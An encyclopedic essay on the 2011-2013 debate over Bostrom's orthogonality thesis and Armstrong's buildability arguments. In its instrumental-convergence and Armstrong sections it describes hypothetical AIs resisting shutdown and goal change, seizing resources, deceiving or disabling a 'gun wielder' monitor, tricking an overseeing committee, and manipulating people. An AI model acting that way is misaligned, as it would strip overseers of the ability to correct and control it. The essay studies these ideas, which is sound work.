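# The orthogonality thesis debate, 2011 to 2013: Bostrom, Armstrong and their critics

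## What Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He was arguing against the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good because it was intelligent. His colleague Stuart Armstrong summarized that belief in a 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*: "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality".

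### Background and dates

Doubts about that belief were in print before Bostrom's paper. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm, because advanced systems of any design would develop certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript, was a robot built only to play chess. A robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a capable enough one would resist being switched off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since more resources make nearly any goal easier to reach.

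Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might lead a machine to benevolence. It might treat people well because doing so benefited it, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these insufficient, or unlikely to occur in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. JoshuaFox (2012), in *Benevolence*, an entry on a wiki that Fox helped to edit, summarized the reasons. People cooperate partly because others can reward and punish them, but human rewards and punishments matter to a machine only while humans are roughly its equals in power. A machine is also unlikely to undergo a moral conversion, because changing its goals would generally make it less likely to achieve its original ones.

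In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a response to a talk by Fox, Lincoln Cannon (2010) found that last step weak. People and even existing programs have competing goals that change their behaviour depending on the context, and Cannon doubted that a mind without this flexibility would count as superintelligent. He still agreed that nobody should rely on benevolence emerging by itself.

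In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) connected the question to an old dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume's view allows a system to have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality rises with intelligence, then a series of machines each designing a smarter successor would lead to what Chalmers called a "morality explosion". He pointed out that either condition could fail, since intelligence might rise without rationality, or Kant might have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain.

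Bostrom's paper was circulating as forthcoming by 2011, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published it in May 2012. Armstrong posted his draft in 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the final version of *General purpose intelligence* appeared in the 2013 volume of *Analysis and Metaphysics*. LessWrong members were still debating the thesis in late 2013. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Its arguments for the thesis differ little from the article's, as the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) notes.

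### The thesis and its terms

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal, as a person might earn money in order to travel. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a position on one doesn't limit the position on the other. Each point on the graph is a possible agent. The picture is loose, since goals don't have an order the way numbers do. On this view, an AI could be extremely intelligent and still care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible.

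By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions will lead to a given result. The definition leaves out the ability to judge which results are worth having. The argument depends heavily on this omission, because it is easy to see how skill at finding plans that work could serve any goal. Someone who counts wisdom or moral insight as part of intelligence will reject Bostrom's wording of the thesis, perhaps without disagreeing with him about what machines could do.

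Bostrom was arguing against a view that people actually hold. They tend to expect a more intelligent agent to be more moral, even when given the narrow definition of intelligence. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). In one of them, 362 people in Britain read about either a machine or a man whose intelligence rose suddenly from very low to superhuman. They were told to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had, but they still rated the improved agent as more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. The increase was about one standard deviation for the machine and about half that for the man.

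The words "more or less" in Bostrom's fuller statement of the thesis cover some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent must also be able to use a goal before it can be said to have it. A description of justice stored in a file is not one of a machine's goals if it never affects the machine's decisions, and connecting it to those decisions may take processing power and perhaps intelligence. Finally, an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might start out brilliant but would soon stop being so. None of these exceptions supports the hope that intelligence brings goodness, since an intelligent agent can easily represent a simple goal like counting sand and has no reason to become stupid to pursue it.

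### If Hume was wrong

Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. The belief that there is water in a glass leads a person to drink only if that person wants water. Likewise, the belief that an act is good would move an agent to do it only if the agent wanted to do good. One argument against the orthogonality thesis is that enough intelligence brings true beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs bring the motivation to act on them. If Hume was right, the second step of this argument fails.

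Many philosophers reject Hume's view of motivation, and Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on it. He gave three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. First, a belief might motivate an agent but be outweighed by a stronger desire. A machine might have some motivation to spare a forest because it believes it ought to, yet cut the forest down because it wants paperclips more. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks sincere moral belief always overrides desire.

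Second, even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, an agent might be arbitrarily intelligent and never acquire them. Someone who rejects Hume's view of motivation therefore still has to show that intelligence guarantees moral knowledge.

Bostrom's third suggestion was that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how beliefs and desires interact would not apply to it. A 2015 essay from Oxford University Press contains a similar idea: even if rational agents with conscious goals and values converge, a machine could avoid converging by being extremely effective without conscious goals or values. But Bostrom added the condition that it must be possible to construct the alien system so that it pursues any given final goal, which is most of what the thesis claims. The suggestion therefore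 shows that the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory, but adds little independent reason to believe the thesis.

Chalmers had accepted that AI designs can keep values separate from reasoning, at least in limited systems. But he did not find it obvious that all AIs would have such a design, or that it would be an effective way to achieve AI.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Bostrom stated the thesis in terms of intelligence and avoided the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. To show the difference, he used a character from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday, though he minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday arrives.

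Suppose a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays must choose on Sunday between a pinprick on Wednesday and an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday. He chooses the operation, although he has the dates right and knows exactly how much it will hurt and how he will feel about it at the time. He may even be very ingenious in persuading the surgeon to agree to the date. Parfit thought the preference itself irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because his argument requires only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent.

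One could object that the man seems to plan poorly. He might pay on Sunday to move his pain to Tuesday and then, on Tuesday, pay far more to make it stop, so a trader who understood him could take his money every week. But his choice of means on each day fits what he wants that day, and the conflict is between what he wants on Sunday and what he wants on Tuesday.

The example shows that a goal's being irrational does not by itself imply that no highly intelligent agent could have it. Bostrom gave much the same answer to moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. He argued that an agent could be superb at means-end reasoning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. The example cannot show that the inference fails in every case. Parfit's man is imaginary and otherwise normal, and someone could still hold that real minds need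 a sense of what is worth wanting in order to become very good at planning.

### Possible, buildable, likely

People who argued about the thesis often had different claims in mind. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent with a given goal could exist. The buildability claim is that anyone who could build an agent that intelligent could build one with that goal. The likelihood claim concerns which goals the AI systems people actually build will probably have.

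Bostrom committed himself to the possibility claim. In a footnote he said that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is "logically possible". He added that this does not mean it would be easy in practice to install a chosen goal in a superintelligence, even for someone who knew how to build one. Designers therefore cannot count on an intelligent machine being good, or on being able to make it good. Armstrong went further and defended a version of the buildability claim, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel mainly disputed how likely such combinations are.

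The three claims need different evidence. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is compatible with intelligence and good values going together in practice. They cite findings that more capable AI models now in use tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to developers training and testing models for that purpose. If greater capability itself were the cause in the kinds of systems that companies now build, that would matter greatly for the likelihood claim. Refuting the possibility claim would still require finding a goal that no highly intelligent agent could have.

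The possibility claim is secure, but it implies very little about how worried anyone should be. Bostrom went beyond it in his conclusion, where he called a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare or moral goodness. He offered little argument for this engineering judgement, and the thesis could be true even if the judgement were false.

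### Why an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom added a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, to explain why even a machine devoted to calculating pi might be dangerous. It holds that some instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He credited the underlying idea to Omohundro but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, he observed, though filing them serves most people's purposes. A pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for as long as that helped it produce digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits from destroying them, so its good behaviour would not be evidence that its final goal was good.

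Bostrom's list also includes what he called goal-content integrity, the preservation of one's own final goals. The reasoning is that an agent chooses whichever option best serves the final goals it has now. If those goals later change, it will work for the new ones instead, and perhaps against the present ones, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. Omohundro illustrated this with an agent that loves books and acquires, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, the goal of burning them, which is a disaster by the standards it had before the change.

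The argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely drop instrumental goals as it learns more about what works. Bostrom thought the reason for protecting final goals was in a sense more fundamental than the reason for surviving, because a program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy as long as something with its goals continues to exist.

Bostrom then listed four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

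- Social signalling. If others can inspect an agent's goals, it may lose good deals because they do not trust it. It could then adopt the keeping of its promises as a final goal and let them check. Omohundro credited Shulman with a darker version, in which an agent gives itself a taste for costly revenge so that nobody dares to harm it.
- Social preferences. Others may care what an agent's goals are, and the agent may change them to please those others or to thwart them.
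- Preferences about its own goals. An agent might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves.
- Storage costs. If part of a goal takes a lot of memory or processing and will almost certainly never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it.

Bostrom adds two further cases in footnotes. In one, an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to restate its goal in new terms. In the other, an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt an altruistic goal towards them, though it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

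In all four listed situations, the agent changes a goal because the change serves goals it already has, not because it has discovered that the goal was bad. A critic who expects a superintelligence to reason its way out of making paperclips therefore has to explain what would motivate it to change its goal, or else suppose that it wanted from the start to have whatever goals are best.

People fit the argument badly. Bostrom granted that they often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. He also granted that someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to love it for its own sake without loving it beforehand, and suggested that such a person might already want to become someone who cares in that way. A commenter on Armstrong's draft went further and concluded that people have only tendencies and vaguely worded values, too weak to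 make anyone insist on keeping them. If advanced AI systems were like that too, the argument would have no definite goal to start from.

Omohundro had offered a reason to think that systems with vague goals would make them more precise. A system that foresees its later versions continuing to modify themselves has reason to spell out its goals, so that those versions keep serving them. But this works only if its goals are already fairly definite. A system with vague goals would have to choose between several precise versions of them, and its present goals might not determine which one to choose.

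## Armstrong's argument that almost any goal can be built

Armstrong argued for more than Bostrom had. In *General purpose intelligence* he claimed that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, and that people who can build a human-level AI can give it any of a very wide range of goals. He then extended this to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or with the help of other AIs.

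Armstrong judged an AI by whether it achieves its goals in varied situations, regardless of how it works internally. Under his informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, then ice cream is one of its goals. The test covers neural networks and evolved programs as well as machines with a goal written into their code.

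### The goals he left out

Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. One is the wish to be stupid, which Bostrom had also treated as an exception. Armstrong added that it is hard to see how an agent with that wish would have become intelligent. Another is the wish to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient. He excluded such goals from the thesis, along with goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to check.

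Armstrong's argument allows for impossible goals. For example, an agent could try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic. It would soon realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

A commenter on the 2012 draft pointed out that the limit on complexity excludes almost all goals. If a goal is any ranking of all possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and any language can describe only a vanishingly small minority of them. The commenter suggested that Armstrong was really defending the claim that if an agent with some goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with that goal is possible too. That is a fair description, and it weakens the thesis little, because people's fears about AI don't involve goals too complicated for any agent to hold.

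Armstrong defended nearly all of Bostrom's thesis about agents that could exist, arguing that, with some exceptions, they can be highly intelligent and have "more or less any final goals". About agents that people could build, he claimed only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their goals. In the draft, he had made the stronger claim that people who could build such an AI could give it more or less any goal. The weaker claim still gives designers a reason to be careful, because they need to worry if an AI could have harmful goals, even if it could not have some others.

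### Agents that could exist

Armstrong began with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as repeatedly acting and receiving an observation and a reward from its environment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and weights each by how plausible it was at the start and how well it fits what the agent has observed. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains, it then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could carry out this calculation exactly. But the method does not depend on what earns the reward, so AIXI would work as hard when rewarded for each paperclip as when rewarded for each life saved.

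The draft claimed that AIXI could pursue any utility function, meaning any rule that assigns a score to outcomes. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only something computed from its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Suppose AIXI receives a reward whenever a counter registers a new paperclip. If it can tamper with the counter, it can collect the reward without making any paperclips. Rewriting AIXI to care about the paperclips themselves is difficult, because the programs it uses to predict its input can represent the world in any way, and nothing marks which part of a program stands for a paperclip.

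Armstrong accepted the correction. In the published paper, he wrote that any *measurable* goal can be paired with a reward signal, and he set aside the difficulties of measuring. AIXI therefore shows that extreme intelligence could serve any reward signal, which is a weaker claim than that it could serve any goal about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, made the same caveat in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, where he noted that it would not be easy to make AIXI-tl, a computable variant, care about creating massive diamonds. He answered that the thesis needs only one suitable design for each goal, which need not be AIXI.

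AIXI has other faults as a model of real machines. *The Problem with AIXI* reports Yudkowsky's complaint that it assumes a barrier between the agent's reasoning and the world, which only sensory input and actions can cross, whereas real agents are part of the world they are learning about. A preprint, *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, goes further and claims to refute the thesis. It argues that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that interprets its programs. The preprint treats this machine as a kind of body and concludes that intelligence cannot be separated from embodiment. This dependence is a good reason not to call AIXI the best possible agent without qualification, but refuting the possibility claim would require a goal that an agent pursues badly whatever machine it runs on.

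Armstrong then asked whether such agents could exist in the physical world. He imagined a physically impossible agent, with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal G, trying to design a real machine that would pursue G. If the agent succeeded, such a machine could exist. If no efficient physical agent could have goal G, the designer would fail, however intelligent it was. The thought experiment makes failure seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

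He also listed what someone who denies the thesis must accept. There must be some goal G for which all of these hold:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not create one.
- A highly motivated human society could not create one, even with a million years and vast resources.
- Neither a rich human society nor an alien one could achieve G itself, however motivated it was.
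- No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to follow G, and no environment could make one evolve.

Armstrong called these extraordinarily strong claims, but he acknowledged that the others all follow from the first, so the length of the list adds no independent evidence. One commenter observed that the claims are strong when made about any particular goal, but the critic needs them to hold only for *some* goal, which is much easier to believe when there are so many goals. Another argued that the conditions about human societies weaken Armstrong's argument, since very few goals would be acceptable to a society in the long term. In a footnote to the published paper, Armstrong wrote that a society's motivation could be a threat from some powerful being. A society under such a threat would make paperclips competently, but as an instrumental goal that serves its final goal of survival.

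### Human-level AI

An agent might be possible in theory but still be too hard for anyone to build. Armstrong assumed that people could build a human-level AI, one that does any task at least as well as an average human, and asked what goals they could give it. The easiest case is a machine with a separate utility function, which its designers can replace without changing the rest of the machine.

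Suppose a planner forecasts that plan A has a 0.9 chance of yielding 10 paperclips and saving 5 lives, and that plan B has a 0.2 chance of yielding 100 paperclips and saving no lives. A plan that fails yields nothing. If the planner counts paperclips, plan A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and plan B is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it picks B. If it counts lives instead, the same forecasts make plan A worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and plan B worth 0, so it picks A.

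This proves that in a machine built this way, skill at forecasting does not favour either goal. It assumes that the goal and the planner are separate parts, so that replacing the goal leaves the planner as good as before. The planner's task in the example is also easy, because it has only two plans to consider. A real planner has to choose which of countless plans to examine, and shortcuts that help it find ways to make paperclips may be useless for finding ways to save lives.

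*Orthogonality is Expensive* argues that full generality would take prohibitive resources, while a specialised system can reuse what it has worked out about recurring problems. Real designs will therefore fall somewhere between full generality and full specialisation. Giving such a system a new goal might make it less capable, at least until it had learned new shortcuts, but someone could still build a system that specialised in paperclips from the start.

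Armstrong knew that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no separate utility function to replace, so he looked for arguments that did not need one. He proposed that if any human has ever had a goal, people able to build AI could build an AI with a similar goal. The claim is most convincing for a digital copy of a particular person's mind, which would have that person's goals. For other designs, he relied on the expectation that people would model AI on human minds and find human goals the easiest to understand.

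Human goals vary widely. Armstrong's examples include those of religious saints, firefighters, conceptual artists and serial killers. A commenter objected that some of these people are not pursuing final goals, since some serial killers dislike their compulsion. Armstrong answered that he was arguing only that such goals exist, so it did not matter if some people didn't fit. He also suggested altering human goals to get non-human ones, for example by taking a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of strangers and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He called this speculative, and it assumes that a humanlike mind would still work well after the change.

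One of Armstrong's proposals starts from instrumental goals, which vary far more among people than final goals do. A person with a gun to their head will solve equations, walk dogs or push buttons in whatever order the gunman demands, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposed a machine with two parts that play these roles. The "gun wielder" is a simple program that measures progress towards a chosen goal, and the other part is a human-level AI that cares most about its own survival. The program punishes or erases the AI if there is too little progress. If the goal is to make paperclips, the AI makes them only to survive, but the machine as a whole behaves as if paperclips were its final goal. A company that pays its employees to do things they don't care about works in a similar way.

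The trick works only for goals that the gun wielder can measure. It also fails if the intelligent part manages to deceive or disable the gun wielder, which it has a strong reason to try. Armstrong thought that a humanlike AI would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, and the gun wielder would then no longer be needed. It is uncertain whether other kinds of AI would do the same.

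Armstrong suggested several further methods, such as changing a program at random and then restoring its lost ability, or building an agent whose only goal is to frustrate another agent. He was nearly certain that these methods could produce any goal a human can understand, though he did not claim that they would produce every goal.

### Superhuman AI

Armstrong considered the orthogonality thesis most vulnerable on the question of whether a superintelligence with almost any goal could be built. The process that creates a superintelligence, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, might never produce certain goals. He distinguished two views opposed to the thesis. According to the *incompleteness* thesis, there are large categories of goals no superintelligence designed by humans could have. According to the *convergence* thesis, all superintelligences designed by humans would have one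 of a small set of goals.

Armstrong had worded both views differently in the draft. Incompleteness required only "some goals" to be out of reach, so a few odd exceptions would have established it. The draft also did not define a small set. A commenter remarked that this made convergence trivially true, because the machines humans design will be a tiny fraction of all possible machines. The published paper defines "small" as smaller than the range of current human motivations.

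Part of Armstrong's case against convergence is that it sounds plausible when described as all rational beings following the same morality, but ridiculous when described as all superefficient algorithms accomplishing the same task. He repeated an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The comparison is a useful check on what the word "rational" suggests, but it will not persuade someone who thinks general intelligence involves abilities that chess does not.

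Armstrong's main argument is based on what builders want. Someone with goal G who builds a superintelligence wants it to share G, for the same reason that an agent protects its own final goals. A builder who has immoral aims and suspects that intelligence leads to morality will try to make an AI that does not care about morality. For the convergence thesis to be true, all such attempts must fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the builder anticipates the problem. Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, suggested that this could happen if the philosophical ability needed for self-improvement also led every agent to the same goal.

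Builders might also fail for ordinary reasons, such as bugs, but this would not support convergence. Armstrong asked why failed attempts should not produce a wider range of goals than the builders intended. A defender of convergence would need to identify a cause that pushes different mistakes towards the same few goals.

Armstrong used the Oracle argument to try to show directly how a superintelligence could have any goal. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose an engineer connects one to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI thinks of possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and takes the one that best accomplishes G. He concluded that the combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who rejects the thesis must also believe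 that Oracles are impossible to build.

Armstrong argued that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. A critic of the orthogonality thesis has to say that only machines with certain goals can have this ability, and that they would lose it if those goals changed, which Armstrong thought very hard to believe.

However, the combined system may be less impressive than Armstrong suggests. The human-level AI can ask only about actions that occur to it, so the pair might have superhuman foresight but only human inventiveness, unless the Oracle also proposes plans. A critic who thinks that intelligence brings goodness could also expect the Oracle to be good and to refuse to help with a massacre. That critic would then have to accept, as Armstrong concludes, that a superintelligence which answers every question accurately cannot be built. This is a large concession,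 because it rules out a superintelligent machine that only makes predictions.

Armstrong also argued that a committee of human-level AIs could keep a moderately superintelligent machine working towards G, unless the machine could always trick them. In another of his schemes, the controllers of an AI that loves humanity promise it something very good tomorrow if it works towards G today. They switch it off at the end of the day and start again the next morning with a fresh copy. A critic who rules this out must hold that people can create an algorithm that does the day's work if it will stay on afterwards, but not one that does the same work if it will be switched off. Armstrong admitted that the scheme might fail, depending on how the AI was set up. For instance, a copy that suspected the plan might refuse to work.

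### What changed after the draft

Armstrong removed a section on a "Bayesian" version of the thesis from the draft. Bayesian reasoning assigns probabilities to possibilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Armstrong expected that shortly before the first AIs were built, researchers would know enough to narrow the likely goals to the ones designers wanted and some specific errors. Until then, he wrote, people who could build a superintelligence could, as far as anyone knew, give it more or less any goal.

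A commenter objected that a Bayesian would ask how *probable* each goal was, and that treating all goals as equally probable would be clearly wrong. Armstrong replied that he had in mind philosophers who say nobody knows which moral theory is true, but a rational being would find it. He argued that, to someone who does not know the true theory, that claim amounts to saying the AI's goals could end up anywhere. Armstrong did not answer the point about probability, and dropping the section made the paper more consistent, since its other arguments concern what is possible.

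The same commenter predicted that a typical AI researcher would agree that someone could build an AI with arbitrary goals, but would still expect their own approach to produce a benevolent one. Armstrong promised to add a disclaimer. The published paper says that real teams will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and that the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to supply good ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* still criticises the paper for continuing an ambiguity in the word "orthogonality". Many people take it to mean "not correlated", which would make the thesis a much stronger claim than a claim about what is possible.

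Another commenter raised the possibility that most goals are unstable. An efficient agent with goal G might be possible, but if its values could drift at all, it would soon move to the "right goal system". A harmful superintelligence could then result only from a deliberate attempt to make one, not from bugs or ignorance. The commenter thought this was enough for the critics' case in practice, and that it made much of Armstrong's argument about superhuman AI less relevant.

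Armstrong replied that such arguments could wait until the foundations were strong, but that he would try to take drift into account. The published paper adds to the convergence thesis the condition that an agent increasing its own intelligence must be unable to do so in a way that preserves goal G. This covers an agent that successfully protects its goal, but not the commenter's case of an agent that tries to and makes small mistakes. But the commenter did not explain why small mistakes would lead towards good goals. An agent whose goal had shifted from paperclips to staples would have a reason to protect its new goal.

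### Does a strange goal make an agent harder to build?

In May 2013, Yudkowsky included the orthogonality thesis in "Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications", a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted a short version from Yudkowsky, that "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

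The Arbital article separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent optimises for it. The strong form is that a goal adds no difficulty to an agent's design beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve it. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine someone offering humanity overwhelmingly valuable goods in exchange for paperclips. People could estimate how many paperclips a policy would produce and look for better policies, and they would still harvest and eat food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need to do the same calculations. This is a good argument that strange goals do not make planning harder, but it doesn't show how to make a machine want paperclips.

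James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström challenged the strong form in "An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis" (2020). They argued that an agent might rewrite its goals to bargain better, provided that other agents could at least partly observe those goals. A machine that values only paperclips might give in to blackmail whenever refusing would leave it with fewer paperclips. If it rewrote its goals to value defying blackmailers for its own sake, and they could see this, they might leave it alone, and it would end up with more paperclips. Bostrom had already listed social reasons for changing a final goal. Miller and his co-authors added that agents in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same goals.

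The pressure they describe favours goals that are useful in bargaining, which need not be good for people. It would also have little effect on a superintelligence without rivals. A commenter on Armstrong's draft had raised a similar question, asking whether very powerful agents that trade with one another would all end up pursuing an average of their goals. Another replied that if the agents' behaviour converged but their goals did not, people would still have to worry about building an AI with the wrong goals, because it would pull the common behaviour in the wrong direction.

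## Would a superintelligence discover morality and act on it?

Armstrong deliberately left moral realism out of *General purpose intelligence*. In the published version, he wrote that philosophers disagree about both what moral realism means and whether it is true, and that no evidence can currently settle the matter. He was mainly asking an empirical question about what motivations people could code into a machine. Nobody expects a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and he wondered whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. A moral realist might answer that it would, because there are moral truths and a sufficiently intelligent bomb would learn them.

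### What the objection needs

A superintelligence would discover morality and act on it only if moral truths exist, enough intelligence leads an agent to find them, and finding them moves the agent strongly enough to change what it does. Moral realism covers only the first condition. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay aimed at Armstrong's version of the thesis, argues that a superintelligence would probably find moral truths because intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including moral ones. Whether those truths would move it to act depends on something like motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it.

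Even if it is true that torture is wrong, as it is true that 7 is prime, a machine might never form a belief about torture, or might believe that torture is wrong and be as indifferent to that fact as most people are to prime numbers. Internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it, rules out complete indifference. But it still allows Bostrom's answer that a stronger desire could outweigh that motivation.

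Internalism also helps the critic less than it seems to. A machine might predict perfectly which acts people will call wrong and use the predictions to manipulate them. An internalist can say that the machine doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, since it isn't motivated to avoid the acts it predicts people will condemn. But the critic then has to show that intelligence leads to sincere moral judgement, even though the machine seems to do very well with predictions alone.

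In November 2013, LessWrong members debated whether the orthogonality thesis conflicts with moral realism. The member who opened the discussion saw no reason why it would, and thought a being could know everything else yet have a terrible blind spot about morality. This member also noted that religious apologists mostly don't argue that any sufficiently intelligent being must be good, though they would find the claim very useful. Another member argued that the two views do conflict, because the thesis is false if people's moral beliefs track an objective morality, and if the thesis is true, people's accurate moral beliefs must be due to luck or to a definition of morality that refers to humans.

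That is an awkward choice for a realist who accepts the thesis. Another option is that people have a special capacity for moral knowledge that, like colour vision, is separate from general intelligence.

A third member suggested why people treat the two questions as one. On some anti-realist views, moral statements express attitudes such as approval, so there are no moral truths for intelligence to discover. These views make the orthogonality thesis easy to accept, and anyone who rejects the thesis probably has to reject these views too. It doesn't follow that anyone who accepts the thesis must be an anti-realist.

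### Does Bostrom's reply only redefine intelligence?

Bostrom replied to moral realists that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. This reply holds even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. He focused on planning because it matters most for predicting what a system will do, and a system that fails every moral standard could still be very powerful.

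John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, called a closely related reply by Bostrom "a dubious definitional game". Bostrom had said that Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays could be highly intelligent, in the sense of being skilled at planning and means-end reasoning. Danaher suspected that a highly skilled planner could not sustain such an attitude. He also thought that skill at means-end reasoning had to include the ability to form accurate beliefs, so Bostrom could not easily exclude accurate moral beliefs. Danaher's doctoral thesis had argued that moral facts are built out of instrumental rationality, which would mean that a superb planner already has the basis for morality.

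The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom can define "intelligence" however he likes, and he had a good reason to define it as he did, since a machine that can outplan everyone is dangerous whatever people call its ability. But he can't establish by definition that planning and moral understanding are separable. If no mind could become superb at planning without also coming to understand morality and act on it, the thesis would be false even on Bostrom's definition. Danaher did not show that planning and morality are linked in this way. He wrote that he had no idea whether anyone could create a superintelligence that was indifferent to future Tuesdays.

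Danaher conceded more in 2014. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, he compared Bostrom's position with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival, which false beliefs can sometimes serve as well as true ones. Danaher expected designers to want AIs with true beliefs, but he found it hard to refute the more modest claim that high intelligence might not bring true beliefs in every domain people care about. He remained inclined towards a version of the moral objection, yet advised people to proceed "as if" the thesis were true, because the philosophy was uncertain and the risks were large.

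His 2012 post also raised the possibility that nihilism is true, which should worry anyone who relies on intelligence to reveal the truth about ethics. If no goal has any real authority and more intelligent agents see this more clearly, they could pursue almost anything.

### The Oxford meeting

The Future of Humanity Institute and another Oxford research programme held AGI-Impacts, the second part of that year's main conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December 2012. AGI is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), included a call for work on predicting and controlling such systems and advertised a $1,000 prize for the best safety paper.

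Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller were the academic organisers. Müller's editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that they received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Most of the roughly 150 people at the main AGI meeting also attended.

In one of the papers, Armstrong and two colleagues tested famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. In another, Miles Brundage argued that ethics itself limits attempts to give machines an ethics. Roman Yampolskiy looked for ways to stop a machine from satisfying its goal through a useless shortcut, and Ben Goertzel presented a design meant to preserve benevolent goals. Anders Sandberg asked whether a digital copy of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer.

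Müller doubted whether rigorous work on the subject was possible yet, because nobody knew what form general AI would take. He worried that the work might look "more like theological speculation". Even people who hope that a superintelligence would already be good are assuming that it would be an agent with goals. Müller asked whether anything could have goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If not, a machine with goals would be able to feel them too, and would therefore deserve moral consideration itself.

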